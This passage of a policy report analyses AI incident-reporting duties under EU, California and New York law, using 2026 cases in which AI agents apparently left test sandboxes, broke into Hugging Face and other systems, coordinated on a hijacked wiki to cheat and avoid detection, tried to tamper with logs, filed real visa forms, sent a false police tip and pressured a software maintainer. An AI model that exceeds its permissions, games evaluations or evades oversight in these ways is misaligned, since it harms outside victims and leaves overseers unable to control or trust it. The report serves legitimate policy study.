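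Under Article 75a, the AI Office can order a developer to keep records and explain its system, but the Office's inspectors may enter only premises in the EU. If the test staff and their computers are in California, the Office depends on the developer to send what it asks for.

California's and New York's laws cover models used only inside the company, while the EU's position is unsettled. The Code supports the Commission's broader view, since signatories commit to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". But under the Code, post-market monitoring starts only when a model goes on the market. Signatories have therefore committed to report serious incidents that happen during testing, but not to monitor for them in the same way as they would after release.

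### What no rule catches

If the gateway had stopped the Hamburg agent, the developer would not have had to report the near miss. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds that the Code still requires signatories to consider near misses at three points outside the reporting commitment: when they identify systemic risks, reassess their safety frameworks and update their model reports. The AI Office could learn of a near miss from those documents or by asking, but it would not be notified within days. A developer that hasn't signed the Code does not have to track near misses at all.

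Deception in testing can also go unreported, but for a different reason. The Code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. Suppose a model does this in a test of its ability to help make biological weapons, and the developer discovers it a week before release. Nobody has been harmed, so the AI Act probably doesn't require a report. California and New York would require one only if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk and the developer had not designed the test to elicit the deception.

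A developer that looks for deception therefore has less to report than one that finds it by accident. There is a reasonable argument for this, since a duty to report every test that finds deception would discourage testing. But the state could hear about only one of two equally dangerous models with the same hidden tendency.

Employees can fill part of this gap. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies even if no incident has happened, but the employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger is that serious. A near miss on a payroll server would be unlikely to qualify.

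The duties miss incidents that only outsiders notice, because nearly every reporting deadline depends on what whoever must report knows. The Code commits signatories to review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell outsiders about any direct reporting channels. A developer that never looks breaks that commitment, but its reporting deadline still doesn't start. California and New York let members of the public report incidents, though neither state has to review these reports. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers' own disclosures. It recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer.

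Without that, authorities may never connect an outsider's report with the developer's. Suppose the Hamburg company had noticed the copying on its own on 5 March. It would have had to notify the data protection authority by 8 March, and would have described an unknown intruder. The developer would have found the file on 20 March and perhaps told the AI Office about an escaped agent on 25 March. If the developer could not identify the server, each authority would know only part of what happened and have no obvious reason to contact the other.

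## Who was told what, and when, in the incidents of 2026?

On 19 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, was investigating an unknown intruder it had found in its servers. OpenAI was investigating an alert it had just received about odd behaviour by its own agents. Neither company knew they were investigating the same break-in until the next day, when they worked out that OpenAI's agents were the intruder.

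### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that did most of what followed. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they got onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board that week.

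The dates below come from OpenAI's report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training get onto the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team, at around the same time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents probing OpenAI's research network | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
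| 5 July | A second alert leads responders to an internal server that agents have taken over | OpenAI's incident responders, who tell the software's maker about the flaw on 6 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by 16 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes an account of the intrusion | The public and law enforcement, but not whose agents they were |
| 19 July | A third alert concerns agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network | OpenAI's security team |
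| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first account | Everyone |

Hugging Face went to law enforcement (the FBI, according to The Decoder) before it knew which model was responsible. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI's delay was almost entirely in detection. Once it had connected its agents to the break-in, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the day after. It was partly lucky to make the connection so soon. The alert on 19 July concerned activity that, by OpenAI's account, was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the name of an OpenAI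 server in its own records. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have needed much longer to make the connection.

One OpenAI team saw unauthorised internet access in late May, 55 days before the company recognised the break-in, but the leaders handling the July alert did not know about it. The technical report concedes that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, uses "should have" instead. OpenAI adds that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but the system was not running on these tests.

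These admissions come from OpenAI alone. METR (2026) investigated the agents' behaviour jointly with the nonprofit Redwood Research, but it looked mostly at 7 to 13 July and agreed not to cover OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI is unlikely to have invented the missed alerts, since they embarrass it, but an outsider can't tell whether there were more.

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face, and a few more in other tests. It said it would "continue to notify service owners directly", which suggests that some owners had not heard from it a week after the first announcement. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed a separate incident on 20 July, in which it paused an unreleased model that had left its test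 environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

### What the authorities heard about the breach

According to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a European Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public. OpenAI would therefore have given notice on 20 or 21 July, well within the five days that the Code of Practice allows for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. These notices may not have been formal reports under Article 55, and Bastians and Herbosch disagree with Küsters about whether the Act required such reports.

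KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes or paraphrases a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. The statement does not include the names of the authorities or the dates of contact.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported in September. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

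Snow was right about the parts of the law that depend on death, injury or enormous damage. The rule on deception is harder to dismiss. Greenblatt reports that the agents spent days trying to trick the test's scoring system, including by trying to tamper with logs. METR and Redwood published that finding more than two weeks after the hearing. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, not the people overseeing them. The state would also have to find that the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. But the spokesperson's statement treats the breach as a cybersecurity matter and doesn't address deception.

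KQED explains the outcome differently, writing that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This overstates the exclusion, which covers tests of deception, not tests of hacking like this one.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener is probably right, because SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours when a model's uninstructed behaviour demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt yet. Still, a report under SB 53 would not have been due until 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI published the main facts.

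Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation of the breach. Alabama has opened one too, according to the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026).

On 16 July, Hugging Face was still working out whether the intruder had reached customers' or partners' data, and it promised to contact anyone affected "as required". If that data included personal information, European and state breach laws could have required Hugging Face, but not OpenAI, to issue notices.

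### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet.

Although the models did break into the companies' real systems, it is less clear here than at Hugging Face that they exceeded their instructions. Anthropic had told them to attack, and a model that believed the instructions would have thought the targets were simulated.

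Anthropic found the three cases by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. It used the agent because it wanted to disclose quickly, but the agent missed a batch of transcripts. Staff found that batch in August while collecting material for METR. It contained a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic published the case on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by which time it had notified everyone affected. Unless the fourth company noticed the intrusion itself, it went at least six months without knowing about it.

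Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

Anthropic has described no injury or deception that would have made any of these break-ins reportable in California. Under the EU's AI Act, they raise the same questions as the Hugging Face breach. The Commission official was speaking in July, before Anthropic had found the fourth case, so the statement about early notice can't cover it.

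### Visa applications and a false tip

A month later, on 9 October, Anthropic published a set of milder incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its models had run commands on an outside server, worked around restrictions on paid data and submitted forms on real websites, some of which belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and notified each agency. It didn't name the organisations, partly at their request, but two of the agencies soon identified themselves.

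The first was the US State Department. In Hoefer's account, Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department said that it had processed none of them and that its systems had not been compromised.

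If someone had caught the May application within a few weeks, Anthropic could have fixed the test before the other 19 applications. This is the strongest argument for closely examining incidents that do no damage.

No AI reporting law seems to have covered the applications, because they injured nobody and the model apparently hid nothing. Federal agencies must report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, but the department said it hadn't had one. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes how the White House responded by demanding that AI companies report such incidents.

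The other agency was the Philadelphia Police Department. Anthropic had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved homicide and used the tip form to claim that it had seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. The instructions forbade the model to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

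Anthropic detected the tip in late September and notified the police on 7 October, a date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The tip had been marked as spam, so no detective spent time on it, but the police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Most of the delay was in detection, since Anthropic took over two months to notice the tip and then between one and two weeks to tell the police.

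No law on AI incidents required that call. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour.

### A test run by a government

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, had its own incident in July while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute found no resulting harm.

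The institute publicly reported the incident on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The test took place in July, so the report came at most 34 days after the event. The most detailed accounts, including the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, came out in October.

A government body knew about this incident as soon as anyone did, but not because of a reporting duty. Britain has no statute on AI incident reporting, and the European and American laws impose duties on companies that develop or sell models, not on a public body that tests them. Anthropic might have owed the AI Office a report if the incident was serious enough. But its deadline under the Code would have started only when it learned what its model had done, and the institute held the records. Outside evaluators can find problems that a developer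 misses, but they add a step before the developer's deadline starts.

### What outside researchers found

In late August, four researchers searching the internet for traces of unauthorised agents found a German-language wiki for programmers that agents had turned into a message board. The agents had made more than 15,000 edits, many of them sharing ways to cheat on tasks or avoid detection. tbreak (2026) dates their first attempt to edit wikis of this kind to 11 May and their first success to 24 May. The site's moderator began deleting pages in June, and the agents made backup pages.

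The researchers published on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day, called it a case of misalignment and promised a framework for disclosing such events within weeks, according to The Next Web.

Accounts differ on who detected the activity first. The Next Web credits the researchers. However, Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* cites two people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. The researchers had also seen OpenAI employees visit the wiki repeatedly after the agents' activity. If the sources are right, at least part of the delay was in reporting rather than detection. OpenAI told Seetharaman and Satter that it had disclosed relevant incidents, and that the wiki activity did not belong in the Hugging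 Face report because it was unrelated to that breach. Four people also said that some inside the company, including legal advisers, resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged one.

The Commission won't disclose the date of OpenAI's report on the wiki, so nobody outside can tell whether OpenAI sent it before the researchers published or in response to their publication.

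On the day the researchers published, Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, noted hints that the agents had used many other wikis. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reported that researchers had identified at least 12 more affected websites by 9 September. Many were obscure. Reuters mentions a high school teacher's chemistry wiki from 2008 and the personal sites of two Polish tech workers, whose owners did not reply to its messages. The University of Toronto said it was looking into the matter. Some of these owners may have first learned that their sites were affected from a reporter's email.

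### How long each step took

The intervals below are in calendar days where the dates allow. A range means that only the month or part of the month is known, and "late September" counts as 21 to 30 September.

| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to notice to those affected | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face, 11 July | 9 days until OpenAI recognised its agents | Same day | 5 days by Hugging Face, 10 by OpenAI |
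| OpenAI agents edit the German wiki, from 24 May | Disputed | Unknown | 103 days, by outside researchers |
| Claude enters a fourth company, January | 6 to 8 months | At most 39 days | 7 to 8 months |
| Claude files its first visa application, May | Unknown | Unknown | 131 to 161 days |
| Claude files 19 more, August | Unknown | Unknown | 39 to 69 days |
| Claude sends the false tip, 18 July | 65 to 74 days | 7 to 16 days | 83 days |
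| Mythos 5 acts against a software project, July | Unknown | Unknown | 4 to 34 days |

In the incidents where the first two intervals are both known, detection took most of the time. A rule requiring notice within 24 hours of detection would have moved the call to Philadelphia up by at most 15 days, and the police would still have waited more than two months. The German wiki is the most likely exception. If OpenAI did know for weeks, a short deadline for telling the wiki's operator could have made a real difference.

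Hugging Face was the quickest case and the one where the victim had a security team able to detect the intrusion, reconstruct it and publish, while the wiki's moderator could only delete pages.

None of these incidents clearly triggered a legal duty for the developer to report to an authority. The Hugging Face breach is the most likely to have done so, under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI filed a report about the German wiki, though the Act may not have required it. Anthropic's calls to Philadelphia and the State Department seem to have been voluntary, as was OpenAI's call to Hugging Face. Everything the two developers published was also voluntary, since no law in force required public disclosure.

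Developers therefore deserve some credit for what is known, but they also chose when to disclose and what to include. Anthropic reported a visa application from May and a police tip from July together in October. OpenAI published a detailed account of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, and outsiders revealed the wiki nine days later.

### Incidents that nobody has found

Each of these cases became public because a victim noticed, a developer searched its records and published the results, a government was running the test, or the agents left traces on the open internet. If an agent only read a few files on a private server, the incident would probably not come to light unless its developer went looking. The wiki incident was easier to find than most would be, because the agents wrote thousands of messages in public and about half of them used names that suggested a link to OpenAI.

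The number of known incidents is a poor guide to which developer has the most. OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the cases here, and they have also published the results of large internal reviews. KQED pointed out in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers did not mean that nothing had happened. By September, Mission Local had reported that Meta had also disclosed unauthorised actions by its agents.

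Anthropic's searches don't give a rate either. They found four break-ins among 481 million transcripts, but most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so their agents had little chance to enter anyone's systems. The search also depended on Claude recognising problems. Anthropic's phrase "no others as serious" didn't rule out less serious incidents, such as those it published a month later.

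The known delays are probably also shorter than the true ones, because nobody can measure a detection delay until the incident is detected. Someone averaging the delays on 1 August would have counted Hugging Face's nine days but missed the January break-in, the German wiki, the first visa application and the false tip, all of which had already happened.

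## Do overlapping duties make reports later or less complete?

In the 2026 incidents, most of the known delay came before the developer noticed anything. Overlapping reporting duties have little effect on that delay. Once a company knows about an incident, they could slow its reports or speed them up, but nobody appears to have measured which happens with AI developers. The closest evidence comes from companies that reported break-ins or faulty medical devices.

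### How several deadlines interact

In the earlier example, where an escaped agent crashes a hospital's server and injures a patient, the developer must report to New York and Illinois within three days, the AI Office within five and California within 15.

The developer could write one report for New York and send it to every authority at the same time, in which case California would receive it 12 days early. Most of the work is in establishing the facts, so sending another copy takes little extra effort. New York may also share its report with other authorities, and the developer would probably not want California to learn of the incident that way.

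Alternatively, the developer could hold back California's report until the 15th day while it learns more. But it could do that if California's law were the only one, so overlap doesn't cause that delay. The bigger risk is that lawyers hold up every report until they agree on which laws apply. With five duties, they have more definitions to argue about, and a company that wants its reports to match may send nothing until they finish. If New York's law clearly applies, the argument can delay reports by three days at most, unless the company breaks the law. But the delay has no fixed limit if it is doubtful whether any of the laws applies.

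Even reports filed on time can interfere with the response, because the few engineers who understand the agent's transcript may be needed for the reports while they also have to stop the agent and help the hospital.

Regulators sometimes let a company delay one report because it must also file another. Telecoms companies had to report certain breaches of customer records to the Secret Service and the FBI. The SEC's 2023 disclosure rule let them wait up to seven business days after that notice before telling investors, according to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk*. A company that notified the investigators on a Monday, and found the breach material the same day, could file on Wednesday of the following week instead of that Friday. Peirce (2023), an SEC commissioner, pointed out that breaches of health information got no such exception.

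### Thinner reports or better checks

Overlap could make reports less complete if a company sends every authority the least that all of them will accept. California and New York ask for only four items. However, a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice must also give the AI Office the chain of events and the evidence that its model was involved. It therefore has to write the fuller account anyway, though it can choose whether to send that account to the states.

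Several reports also let authorities check one against another. If the developer tells California that a patient had a minor injury, and the hospital tells its own regulator that the patient needed surgery, an official who sees both reports can notice the discrepancy. This works only if someone can tell that the two reports describe the same incident. CISA had a similar aim when it revised its form in November. It expects better data to help it connect activity that would otherwise look like separate incidents, Mascellino reports. Secrecy rules and incompatible forms make matching reports harder.

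### The burden of American cyber rules

The Department of Homeland Security's 2023 review found 45 federal cyber reporting requirements in force at 22 agencies, with seven more expected, according to IT Brew's *Cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex, federal report finds* (2023). Some agencies wanted a web form, others a secure file transfer or an email, so companies had to do extra work to report the same facts. *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* notes that the agencies also disagreed on whether an ongoing internal investigation counts as a cyber incident, a question that can take up lawyers' time as a deadline approaches.

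In July 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations, 48 of which require companies to report incidents, to 27 agencies in all (*Cybersecurity Regulations*, 2026). GAO ran its own keyword searches of federal regulations and may have counted differently from the 2023 count, so the number of rules hasn't necessarily grown since then.

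Fifteen of the 48 rules concern finance. No bank has to follow all 15, because some apply only to other institutions, such as credit unions or trading platforms. GAO therefore calls the requirements "potentially" duplicative. It compared the rules' texts and did not measure how many companies filed the same facts twice or how late they filed.

GAO relied on companies' own accounts of how they are affected. Its March report, also titled *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), summarises a panel of seven industry representatives, each from a different sector. Three or four of them said that duplicate reporting takes time away from responding to incidents or strengthening security. One said, "We want to spend time responding to an incident instead of checking boxes".

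Another panellist's sector already requires a report within one hour, and CIRCIA will add one within 72 hours. The second report can't delay the first, which is due 71 hours earlier, but it can take up time on the second and third days that staff might otherwise spend restoring systems. The complaint is plausible, but it is more about slower repairs than late reports. The panellists would also benefit from fewer rules, and they offered no measurements.

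The 2023 review has led to little change. Cybersecurity Dive reported in July 2026 that the department had shown no evidence of carrying out its own council's recommendations, and that a forum where regulators coordinate cyber rules had been dormant since late 2024. CIRCIA's final rule is the next chance to reduce the overlap. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, says "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

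### What happened when the SEC added a deadline

The closest thing to a test of overlap is the SEC's 2023 rule, which added a duty for companies that already had to give notice of breaches under other laws. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (Bell, 2026), a University of Washington doctoral thesis, examines disclosures before and after the rule. After it, companies were more likely to announce a breach on Form 8-K, which companies use to tell investors important news, and as a result they disclosed breaches far sooner after discovering them.

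The first filings became shorter and less specific, but companies were more likely to discuss in them whether the incident was material and to file a follow-up. Share prices reacted more strongly to 8-Ks than to other breach disclosures, even after Bell adjusted for the severity of the incidents. This suggests that investors found the 8-Ks more informative, or at least easier to use.

This fits the idea that the shortest deadline determines how quickly reports are filed. It is weaker evidence about overlap in general, because the new duty, besides overlapping with the old ones, had a short deadline and made the news public. A single duty with a four-day deadline might have produced the same quick, thin first filings, and adding a second duty with a 60-day deadline might have changed nothing.

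Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) also found that companies reported quickly in the first year but gave only minimal detail. According to IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025), companies described the material impact of fewer than 10% of the incidents they disclosed.

The 10% figure overstates the problem. Some companies used the mandatory part of the form before they had found any material effect, and in May 2024 the SEC told them to use a voluntary part for such cases. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counts 41 companies that disclosed incidents from April 2024 onwards, of which 26 used the voluntary part and 15 the mandatory one. It also reports more detail in recent filings, particularly the mandatory ones. The early filings may therefore have lacked detail partly because companies were still learning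 a new rule.

### Can anyone trust the discovery date?

Studies of delay usually measure from the date a company says it discovered the incident. In *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, Lin and She (2025) tested whether that date is reliable. They took 250 material cybersecurity incidents that companies disclosed between 2010 and 2021, when state laws set the deadlines, and looked at when insiders sold shares.

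Insider sales rose sharply in the ten trading days before the reported discovery date and then returned to normal. Extra sales occurred in 24% of the incidents and were worth about $1 million on average. The pattern held when Lin and She compared each company with a similar one that had never had an incident. The most likely explanation is that some managers knew about the breach before the company officially discovered it.

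The 24% may include companies that did not lie, since an executive may sell shares for reasons unrelated to a breach, and one who knew about a breach may not have told the people who wrote the report. The study is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

Suspicious dates were more common when the incident was severe and when the company was under deadline pressure. Companies with suspicious dates tended to file near the end of the permitted period and say more about how they had fixed the problem. So a late report can be fuller than a prompt one, and it would appear on time to a regulator that looked only at the filed dates.

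Lin and She did not test what happens when a company has several deadlines. Each additional short deadline might increase the temptation to misstate the discovery date. But a company that gives a false date to three authorities has to keep its account consistent with all three, and any of them might find an email that contradicts it.

### Late and missing reports under a single rule

Companies also report late when they have only one regulator to satisfy. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4.4 million reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. The manufacturers had 30 days to report a death, injury or malfunction after learning of it.

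| When the FDA received the report | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 71% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | About 15% |

BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, a press release about the study, counts over 1.2 million late reports, but that total includes reports without usable dates. About 600,000 were demonstrably late, including 1,004 reports of deaths.

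Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Every manufacturer in the study faced the same American deadline, so the number of rules doesn't readily explain why the late reports were so concentrated. The concentration might reflect poor systems at those companies, or partly that they sell many devices. The study couldn't establish the cause. Many device makers must also report incidents abroad, so the data don't describe companies with no overlapping duties.

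Reports about the riskiest devices were late most often, so a serious hazard evidently doesn't guarantee a prompt report. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those about high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those about low-risk devices.

These figures leave out events that nobody reported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals about medical devices. About 45% said they had encountered an adverse event (16 studies, 4,881 participants), but only about 17% said they had ever reported one (17 studies, 5,373 participants). The results varied greatly between studies and the two groups of respondents were not identical, so the difference between the two figures is not the share of events that went unreported. Still, the gap is large, and it arises before any manufacturer has to decide whether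 to tell the FDA.

A company can report an incident late because its staff don't pass information to the right person in time. In 2020 the Irish data protection authority fined Twitter €450,000 under the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, for notifying it late of a breach and documenting the breach poorly. Staff at Twitter's American parent had recognised by 3 January 2019 that a bug might require a GDPR notice, but somebody failed to tell the company's data protection officer, and the authority did not hear about it until 8 January, two days after the deadline. A frontier developer with a test team in San Francisco and a compliance office in Dublin could easily make the same mistake. Such cases don't show how often companies report late, because authorities choose which companies to fine.

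### What nine other industries suggest

Wei and Heim compared how reporting systems are built, using a framework with seven dimensions. The right-hand column below applies that framework to the EU's duty for frontier models.

| Dimension | Options | Article 55, with the Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Mainly accountability, though the final report supports learning |
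| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties, governments | The developer, to the AI Office |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | All three |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to a hazard, near miss or harm | Mainly harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
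| What happens afterwards | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Possible requests for information, evaluations and fines |

They then reviewed American systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They chose industries with well-established reporting, so the study is useful for finding designs that work but not for estimating how often such designs fail. They also did not measure whether companies with more duties report later.

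Wei and Heim conclude that thresholds for mandatory reports need to be clear and well scoped. A vague threshold helps companies avoid reporting, while one that is too low gives the authority too many reports of little use. Mandatory systems usually cover severe harm and can supply most of a regulator's information. By one estimate, device manufacturers file 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database because the law requires them to.

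People may still learn too little from mandatory reporting, because severe harm is rare and the companies that must report may not have all the information. Wei and Heim therefore also recommend voluntary channels for employees, users and outsiders. Near-miss reporting is usually voluntary. It could be made mandatory, but Wei and Heim found agreement across the studies they reviewed that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

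They doubt that aviation's voluntary system would work as well for AI. Developers compete hard and are reluctant to share technical information, and the AI industry has almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes. Some of the few railway companies that joined a similar programme later left because they thought it was ineffective.

Wei and Heim's evidence on overlap seems mixed. Multiple channels helped the US aviation regulator count collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Employees of the air traffic service supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that others had already filed. But Wei and Heim also cite the federal cyber rules as a case where fragmentation makes data hard to combine, and healthcare studies in which the burden of filing discouraged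 reporting.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of overlap. In the wildlife case, pilots, airports and air traffic staff each reported what they had seen, so a second report often added something new. Under the cyber rules, one company reports the same information to several agencies. If the payroll company and the developer both report the agent's login, each adds evidence that the other lacks, but reports from the developer to five different offices would mostly repeat each other.

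### How much of this applies to frontier developers?

The complaints about paperwork in cyber reporting apply least to frontier AI developers. A frontier developer has far fewer AI reporting duties than there are federal cyber rules, the state reports are short, and GAO's panellists said that small organisations struggle most. A company that spends billions of dollars on computers can afford staff to complete a four-item form. But only a few of its employees may understand a particular agent, and a serious incident could still overload them.

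The findings on discovery dates apply more strongly to AI. After an ordinary data breach, a bank may notice the fraud or a criminal may offer the data for sale. A device maker often hears of a failure from a hospital. But when an agent quietly enters a server, the developer's own transcript may be the only record that explains what happened, so an outsider could hardly check when the developer first knew. Lin and She's method wouldn't help with a private developer, because it relies on publicly traded shares.

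Averages from thousands of companies are also a poor guide to an industry with perhaps five or six developers. In the device study, three manufacturers shaped the overall result. In such a small industry, one company's practices could determine whether reporting looked prompt, regardless of how many duties the law imposed.

No study appears to provide direct evidence that overlapping duties have made a frontier developer's reports later, less complete, or better. The 2026 incidents don't answer the question, because none clearly triggered even one legal reporting duty for the developer. The European Commission has not published the reports it received, and California has not yet published its first summary.

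Evidence from other fields gives some reason to expect that adding a short deadline to longer ones will make the first report earlier and less complete. It gives much less reason to think that the number of duties by itself causes late reporting, since device makers reported late even under a single duty.

A better test begins on 1 January 2027, when New York's 72-hour deadline takes effect alongside California's 15-day one. If reports to California start arriving within three days of discovery, New York's deadline is probably the reason. The test is limited because very few incidents meet the definition and Illinois's law is likely to start at the same time. California also asks developers for the date of the incident but not the date they discovered it, so its records may not show whether a late report came from slow detection or slow reporting.

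## Does legal risk make reports less candid?

Suppose the developer's engineers in the payroll case had known since January that the test network's gateway was open, and one of them had twice asked for a fix. A candid report would include this. A report that mentioned only "a configuration issue affecting network isolation" could arrive on time and contain no false statement, but its readers wouldn't learn that the developer had ignored two warnings, the fact most useful to other developers.

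The developer has good reason to prefer the vaguer version, because several readers could use the missing fact against it.

| Reader | What it could do with "staff had known since January" |
|---|---|
| AI Office | Argue that the developer failed to manage a risk, which can lead to a fine |
| California's attorney general | Argue that the developer did not follow its own published framework |
| Payroll company | Support a negligence claim, because the developer could have foreseen and prevented the break-in |
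| Federal prosecutors | Argue that the developer was reckless, if the agent did something criminal |
| Investors | Argue that the developer's earlier statements about its safeguards were misleading |

Much of this evidence exists before anyone drafts a report. Hoefer points out that in their October guidance, NIST, the NSA and CISA ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, analyse root causes and write after-action reports. A company that follows this advice well also creates better evidence for anyone who sues it.

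### The copy with the least protection

If the developer sends the same root cause analysis to the AI Office, New York's AI office and the payroll company, officials must keep their copies confidential, but the payroll company can attach its copy to a lawsuit. A developer that wants to use one text for everybody therefore has to write it for the recipient whose copy is least protected. It could write a fuller version for the authorities, but then it would have to explain any differences if both versions came out.

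Overlapping duties probably reduce candour most by adding recipients. Each new recipient has its own secrecy rules and, like New York's AI office, may be able to pass the report on to others.

A report kept from the public can still end up in court. California's exemption stops a journalist from getting the report from Cal OES under the public records law, but a plaintiff can still demand the developer's own copy during a lawsuit. In Europe, the revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once an injured person has made a plausible claim. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026.

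Legal privilege makes the problem worse. It lets a company withhold some communications with its lawyers, and some material prepared for litigation, from an opponent. In most American courts, a company that voluntarily gives a regulator its lawyer's confidential advice can no longer withhold that advice from plaintiffs. The developer's lawyers therefore have a reason to send regulators only the facts and leave out the analysis.

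### What lawyers do to written findings

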